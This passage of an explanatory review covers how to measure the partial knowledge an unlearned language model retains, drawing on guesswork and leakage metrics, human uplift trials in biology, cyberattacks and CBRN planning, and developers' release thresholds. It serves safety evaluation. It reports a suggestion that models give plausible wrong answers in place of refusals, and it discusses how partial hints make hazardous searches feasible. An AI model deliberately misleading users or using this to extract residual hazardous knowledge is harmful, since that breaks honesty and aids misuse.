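Partial progress also has to survive interruptions. Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One loses all unfinished work at every interruption, while the other builds stable units of about ten parts. If there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimates that the first takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. A project is like the silent lock when every step must succeed in one go, and more like the clicking lock when people can check and keep the result of each step.

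Partial knowledge is most dangerous when it makes an otherwise impractical search feasible, which depends on how much time or money each attempt takes. At ten seconds per try, the hints cut the average time to open the silent lock from 61 days to 85 minutes. At one day per try, they cut it from about 1,435 years to 1.4 years. Someone who can make only ten tries will probably fail even with the hints, which raise the chance of success from 0.001% to 1%. With 1,000 tries, the chance rises from 0.1% to 98%. With a million tries, the chance is already 95% without the hints.

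### Guesswork

Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, gave a general formula for the average number of guesses. Massey's example is a codebreaker who has narrowed down the possible keys and must try the remaining ones in turn. The best strategy is to go from most to least probable, which gives

E[G] = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

where p₁ is the probability of the likeliest candidate, p₂ that of the next, and so on. Later researchers call this quantity guesswork or guessing entropy.

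The formula assumes accurate probabilities. If the probabilities come from an unlearned model, a person may need far more or far fewer guesses than they expect.

| Model | Guesses expected from the model's probabilities | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 1.18 | 1 |
| Half-knowing | 1.65 | 2 |
| Ignorant | 2.5 | 2.5 on average |
| Misinformed | 1.18 | 4 |

The knowing and misinformed models look equally helpful in the middle column, so a tester needs the answer key to tell them apart.

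In *Mismatched Guesswork*, Salamatian, Liu and colleagues (2019) study what happens when someone guesses in an order based on the wrong probabilities. One result they use covers distortions that raise every probability to the same power and rescale the total to one, as changing a model's temperature does. A positive power keeps the order the same, so the guesser needs no extra guesses. A negative power reverses the order, so the most likely answers come last. An unlearning method that only flattens a model's probabilities would therefore leave the model just as useful to a patient guesser, even if the information score fell almost to zero.

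Guesswork is also only loosely related to entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits. Massey proved that when the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses is at least 2^H/4 + 1. For the silent lock, H is 20 bits without hints and 10 with them, so this minimum falls from 262,145 to 257. Entropy gives no useful upper limit on the average. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 99% and a million others share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy is only 0.28 bits, but the average number of guesses is about 5,000.

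That average is misleading too, because the first guess is right 99% of the time. An adversary who can move on to another target after one failure would care about how often the first guess is right and ignore the rare cases that take many guesses.

### Leakage and the value of a guess

Min-entropy, another measure from the theory of information flow, measures how hard a secret is to guess on the first try. It is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely candidate. Leakage is how much min-entropy falls when someone receives information. With the silent lock, the hints raise the chance of success on the first try from 1 in 1,048,576 to 1 in 1,024, a leakage of 10 bits.

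Like top-answer accuracy, a measure based on one guess can miss partial knowledge that would pay off on the second.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst specify what each guess is worth. A gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit of making guess w when the truth is x. The value of a person's knowledge is the best expected gain they can achieve:

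V = max over w of Σ p(x) × g(w, x)

Leakage compares V before and after the person receives the information. The gain function can reward a guess close to the secret, a guess at part of it, or a correct guess within a set number of tries. For someone with 1,000 tries at the silent lock, the hints raise V from 0.001 to 0.98.

A gain function can also include the loss from a failed attempt. Suppose a person can try one setting once, gaining 1 if it is right and losing c if it is wrong. Trying is worthwhile only if the probability of success is above c/(1 + c). The hints raise this probability from 0.25 to 0.5. If c is 0.5, the threshold is one third, so trying is worthwhile only with the hints. If c is 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the hints have no value because trying is not worthwhile even with them.

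Leakage can be measured as a ratio or a difference. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, studies both. A tester who reports only the ratio can make a tiny risk sound large. On the first try at the silent lock, for example, the hints multiply the chance of success by 1,024 but add less than 0.1 percentage points. On a single setting, they only double the chance but add 25 percentage points.

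Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that combines the two ideas. They define impermissible information leakage (IIL) as

IIL = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

where p(before) and p(after) are an adversary's belief in the correct answer before and after consulting the model. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as one from 0.1 to 0.9. Weighting it by the final belief gives 0.03 bits in the first case and 2.85 in the second.

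IIL also differs from mutual information, which measures any gain in certainty. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a developer should not mind if an adversary becomes sure of a wrong answer, so IIL measures only increased belief in the right answer.

If a person starts with no knowledge and adopts the model's probabilities, the half-knowing model leaks 0.38 bits and the knowing model leaks 1.70 bits. The misinformed model's IIL is −0.07 bits, compared with −3.64 bits of information over chance, so confident errors offset very little of the leakage from other answers. For example, the earlier model that half-knew 81% of the answers and was misinformed about the rest averaged zero bits of information over chance, but its average IIL is 0.30 bits.

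A drawback of the weighting is that the score for a multi-step task depends on how the task is divided into questions. The hints for the silent lock leak 5 bits if the combination is scored as ten separate questions, but only 0.01 bits if it is scored as one. The single-question score is so low because the person still gives the right combination a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Neither figure depends on how many combinations the person can try, so IIL should accompany an estimate of search effort rather than replace it.

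### When the model is wrong

A misinformed model can set an adversary back, but the lock example suggests that this is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose each of the model's ten hints independently has a 10% chance of excluding the right position. The chance that all ten are correct is only 35%. A careful person would first try the combinations that fit every hint, then those that contradict one, then two, and so on, which takes about 20,100 tries on average. That is 39 times as many as with perfect hints, but 26 times fewer than with no hints.

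Bad hints can at most roughly double the number of tries that blind search needs, whereas good hints reduced the search a thousandfold. If every hint excluded the right position, the person would reach the right combination among the last 1,024, and no guessing order can do worse than that on average.

Misinformation protects better when attempts are slow or limited. At ten seconds per attempt, the 10% error rate raises the average time from 85 minutes to 56 hours, which a determined person could manage. At one day per attempt, the average rises from 1.4 years to 55 years. Someone who can make only one attempt wastes it if they trust a wrong answer.

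The adversary may also find the error without acting on the answer. A person who asked the misinformed model for the capital of Kazakhstan could check a recent map and see that Almaty was wrong. Developers therefore cannot count a confident error as safe unless the correct answer is hard to look up.

### What other sources already supply

Partial knowledge in a model matters less if the same hints are easy to find elsewhere. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with a model over what they can do with other available resources. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measure it against public tools alone, such as an ordinary search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

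Suppose a public source also rules out two wrong positions on each setting of the silent lock. If it rules out the same positions as the model, the model's hints add nothing, and the person still has 1,024 combinations to try. If the positions ruled out by each source are independent, the two sources together identify the right position on two thirds of the settings on average, and the average number of remaining combinations falls to (4/3)^10, or about 18. Two weak sources can therefore be much more useful together than either one alone, depending on how much they overlap.

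Those sources can include other models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of people with little biology training, points out that earlier uplift studies typically assess one model at a time and so overlook what a user might combine from several.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already on the internet, but that general-purpose AI lets novices find it and put it in context faster. In the lock example, this would make each attempt faster without removing any combinations. A model could therefore provide uplift even if every fact it knew was public, and a test of its residual knowledge would not measure that uplift.

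The multiple-choice format can also exaggerate the value of partial knowledge, because the test supplies the candidates. A model that can eliminate Bishkek and Tashkent from a list may be of little use to someone who has no list. Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, where the model helps someone create a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. Ruling out candidates seems more relevant to revisionist uplift, since that person already has candidates to compare. Repeated sampling could supply candidates, but this would help only if the model sometimes produces the right one.

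### Steps, alternative routes and practical skill

Risk models for AI misuse offer a way to combine these conditions. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm for each type of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

When every step of an attack must succeed, the adversary's probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having worked. The added risk from AI is the probability of success with AI minus the probability without it.

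One of those steps may require practical skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people usually gain by doing a task. Better odds on the other steps still multiply the overall chance of success, unless the person has no chance of completing the practical step. Suppose a task has four knowledge steps that a person guesses correctly with probability 0.25 each, and a practical step that succeeds 2% of the time. Narrowing each guess to two equally likely options raises the overall chance sixteenfold, from about 1 in 12,800 to 1 in 800. Success remains unlikely for one person making one attempt, but the increase would matter more with many people or many attempts.

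Poor practical skill also makes feedback less reliable. If a clumsy person can open a one-setting lock only 20% of the time even with the right position, a failed try does not prove that the position was wrong. Cycling through all four positions until the lock opens takes an average of 18.5 tries, compared with 9.5 for two. Poor skill therefore makes the task harder, but it also makes a hint that rules out two positions more useful to someone who persists, because the hint saves an average of nine tries instead of one.

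Models may supply some tacit knowledge themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a private multiple-choice test of troubleshooting and of facts known mainly to people in the field. Every model tested scored above 63%, the level of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. But choosing the right explanation on a test is easier than doing the work, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) raises the possibility that benchmarks overestimate how useful models are to untrained novices. The next section covers the evidence from human trials.

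Alternative routes change the calculation again. If either of two independent routes will do, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose an adversary can try two independent routes to the same goal, and partial knowledge raises the first route's chance of success, p₁, from 0.25 to 0.5. If the second route works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one route works rises from 33% to 55%. If the second works 80% of the time, that chance rises only from 85% to 90%, so removing knowledge of one route achieves little when another is easy.

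These formulas leave out some effects of partial knowledge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that a step that almost always succeeds can still vary in quality, which changes the odds that later steps succeed. Help with planning could also let more people make an attempt, or let each person make more attempts. Reliable figures are also scarce. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence for biological risk too limited to support a numerical threshold.

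### Why average bits need not track uplift

An average score gives every question the same weight, but an adversary may need only a few of the answers. In the next table, three models each give ten bits of correct information about the lock, an average of one bit per setting. The last column assumes that a public source already gives the right positions for settings 1 to 5.

| What the model supplies | Combinations left without another source | Combinations left with the public source |
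|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Two positions ruled out on every setting | 1,024 | 32 |
| The full answer for settings 1 to 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The full answer for settings 6 to 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

All three models have the same average score, but they differ in how much they help an adversary who also has the public source. One gives no extra help, one leaves 32 combinations to try, and one lets the adversary open the lock.

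A model with a lower average can be more dangerous. Suppose a test has 200 four-option questions, and only five of them cover steps that an adversary could not work out from other sources. One model rules out two wrong options on 40 of the less important questions and does no better than chance on the rest, so it averages 0.2 bits per question. A second model does the same on only the five critical questions, so it averages 0.025 bits. The second model reduces the possible combinations of answers to the critical questions from 1,024 to 32, while the first leaves all 1,024.

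Experts could identify the critical questions before the test, so that testers can report those results separately. In the risk-modelling method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts already estimate how indicators such as benchmark scores affect each part of a risk model. They could do the same for individual questions. Because there are so few critical questions, a single odd result could change the conclusion, so testers would need to ask each one in several wordings.

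The public version of WMDP leaves out sensitive material, so it may contain few of the questions whose answers would most help an adversary. Li and colleagues compared it with their private questions by average accuracy, which could not show whether a model had kept the few most useful answers.

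## What human trials show about partial help

The chance that a person succeeds with a model's help depends on things no knowledge test measures, such as how well they act on good advice and whether they notice bad advice. Researchers can measure the combined effect by comparing people given a language model with people given only the internet. Two such studies from 2026 seem to disagree. One found almost no difference in a laboratory, and the other found a large difference on written and computer tasks.

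### The laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory study, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core workflow. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but language models were blocked. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

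The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Given the rates they observed, they estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, whose forecasts were 27% with models and 12% without.

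### Progress short of completion

The main outcome gives no credit for partial progress, like all-or-nothing marking on a select-all question. Someone who finished two core tasks and most of the third counts the same as someone who never started, so the researchers also looked at the data in several other ways.

| Outcome | Result | When the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | In advance, as the main outcome |
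| The core task with the highest success rate | 68.8% with models, 55.3% without (P = 0.059) | In advance, as a secondary outcome |
| Success on a typical task, pooling all five | 1.42 times as likely with models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Afterwards |
| Progress through the steps of each task | 81% to 96% probability of a positive effect, depending on the task | As an exploratory analysis |

For the last row, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. If the steps were independent, chance would almost never produce such a result. But anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a few people who started well can raise the figures for a whole task.

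The 81% to 96% range is the probability, under the researchers' statistical model, that the effect is above zero, not the size of the effect. At the lower end, this leaves a 19% chance that AI models made no difference or did harm.

Both the pooled and the step-by-step analyses deserve less weight than the main outcome, because researchers who choose an analysis after a trial can unintentionally favour one that shows an effect. The researchers compared several statistical models before selecting one for the pooled estimate, although the alternatives gave broadly similar results. The best support for partial progress comes from intermediate milestones, one per task, which the researchers had registered in advance. The group with models reached these milestones more often on every task but one.

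The results suggest that models helped people start and make progress but did not clearly help them finish. Some of that progress might have led to completed work if the trial had lasted longer.

### Advice that was partly right

In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied collection before starting any hands-on work. The original analysis found that nearly everyone in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Most of them still failed the task, so they seemed to lack practical skill.

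Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The original coding had counted these requests as correct. A conformal set can mislead in the same way if it contains the right answer only because it is large.

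| Stage, for the group with models | Original analysis | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | Not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

The success rate was 21% overall (12 of 56) and 41% among people who had made the right choices (12 of 29). The higher figure may overstate how easy the practical work was, because people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Even so, many failures that had looked like clumsiness were due to wrong choices.

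Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. So the lack of uplift in 2025 is weak evidence about current models.

This task also comes closest of any in the trial to testing partial knowledge, because the models could help people get started but were unreliable on a choice that had to be exactly right. In the original analysis, people with models submitted their first request sooner than the internet group but, by a lenient measure, asked for the right materials at a similar rate.

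### Written and computer tasks

The company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. It used eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, each using either models or only the internet.

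The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The gain is large by either measure, though the results on six of the eight problem sets come from the same ten people.

Three of the problem sets used select-all questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The researchers also gave partial credit on these questions by counting how many options a person would have to add or remove to correct their answer. People with models came closer to the correct answer on all three sets each time the researchers checked, so all-or-nothing marking does not fully explain the improvement.

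Models did not help on one set, a long virology problem on which people scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that problem. The researchers suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have helped most. If so, this is a real example of another source supplying what the model would otherwise have added.

Novices with models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for models alone and 32.5% for experts without models. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

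People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but deferring to a model with only partial knowledge could lead users to adopt its mistakes. Participants were also poor at telling when they were wrong. When they reported complete confidence, they averaged about 45% with models and 35% without.

The researchers suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere. Wrong answers from any misinformed model would stop only people who cannot check them. The study did not directly compare wrong answers with refusals.

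### Why the two results differ

Model strength is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the two studies, since participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Chance may account for part of the gap. The central estimates are far apart, but the intervals just overlap. The lower end of the written study's interval, converted from an odds ratio, is an accuracy about 2.4 times as high with models as without, while the upper end of the laboratory study's interval is 2.62.

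The tasks differed more. On a written task, a model can produce a complete answer for the user to copy, but in the laboratory a person had to turn the advice into physical work and get three tasks right. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does. Because the internet group also had YouTube, the models could add less.

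Novices also had to get the right advice out of the models, and a beginner who does not recognise a wrong answer has little reason to ask a better question. In the laboratory, 40% of novices with access to models never uploaded an image. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful on the one task where the researchers could test this, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

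### Trials by governments and developers

Other studies show a similar contrast between planning and doing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also mentions internal studies in which novices with models succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more did better. It gives no success rates, so these studies are difficult to compare with the Active Site result.

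The institute also commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial of computer attacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to AI. Participants worked through three simulated multi-stage attacks. The differences in full completion were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical experience.

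AI helped novices most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to continue. Participants in the laboratory trial made similar early progress, and seeing this pattern in two unrelated subjects makes both findings more credible. However, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, which may have reduced the benefit.

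In Amazon's study, the largest of these, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited training to write plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts who did not know whether a model had helped then rated the plans. Only the radiological plans met the threshold the researchers had set for "material" uplift.

The quality of the instructions did not predict whether plans met the threshold. Experts rated 69% of model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of radiological ones as having expert-level instruction, yet the chemical plans did not meet the threshold. In at least one subject, the model had significant but opposite effects on new and existing plans, so the same knowledge can help someone in one situation and hinder them in another.

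### The missing trial of a weakened model

All these trials tested capable models, so none shows how much a model with only partial knowledge of a subject would help. No published trial appears to have given people an unlearned or filtered model.

Gupta and colleagues come closest to measuring residual knowledge. After finding uplift in the radiological domain, Amazon trained the model further on adversarial examples and updated the content moderation system. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This shows that the combined safeguards worked under the test conditions, but it cannot show what the model still knew, since a refusal can hide knowledge.

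A trial of residual knowledge would need four groups. One would have only the internet, and the other three would also have either the original model, the unlearned model or a reference model. The difference in performance between the last two groups would be the uplift from residual knowledge. The reference model would have to match the unlearned model in general ability, since a model that wrote or reasoned less well would help less regardless of what it knew. The trial could use a harmless subject, such as repairing an unusual machine.

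Such a trial could not rely on completion rates alone. Suppose 6.6% of people complete a task without the extra knowledge, as in Active Site's internet group. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 1,500 per group to have the same chance of detecting a 1.42-fold rise, the size of the pooled estimate. Researchers would need to register a step-by-step score in advance and check that each step was done correctly, which the reanalysis of the materials task shows is easy to get wrong.

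The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group that employs one of the study's senior authors. Most of that cost was fixed, and adding another model for participants to use would be straightforward, so cost may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Finding people who can run such studies is harder.

### From test results to release decisions

Major developers publish safety frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds. According to Gupta and colleagues, developers using these frameworks largely assess whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, whether it lets them produce and use a weapon reliably, and whether it helps them materially more than other resources do. Developers differ considerably in how they test for these things.

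Knowledge tests usually come first because they are quick. METR explains that companies could once use below-expert scores to help rule out a risk. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, and these high scores leave the risk uncertain, so human trials have become more important. But a careful trial can take many weeks, while a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

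METR therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies apply to each model. If a trial later showed more risk than expected, the company could strengthen its safeguards. This fix would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall it. A developer who relies on unlearning for such a model has to detect any residual knowledge before release.

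Amazon's study uses a set of criteria to turn trial results into decisions. To count as material, an improvement must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale. It must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. Other criteria cover the quality of the instructions and the estimated chance of success. If a model meets all of them, the researchers conclude that it provides uplift and call for safeguards and a retest before broad release.

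These rules guard against false alarms, but they could miss the kind of help that partial knowledge gives. A rise in the estimated chance of success from 1% to 10% would fall short of the threshold, although it is a tenfold increase. Ruling out wrong options probably helps most with revising a plan, so requiring an effect on new plans as well could exclude this help. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans by nearly enough to meet the threshold but produced no technical uplift, and the result did not count as material.

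None of these criteria limits how much partial knowledge a model may have. Gupta and colleagues argue that the criteria cover aspects found in most developers' frameworks, which suggests that such limits are at least uncommon. A developer could set such a limit by requiring an unlearned model to score no better than a reference model on the questions experts consider critical. But without a trial of weakened models, nobody could say how much uplift a model would provide if it scored a given margin above the reference.
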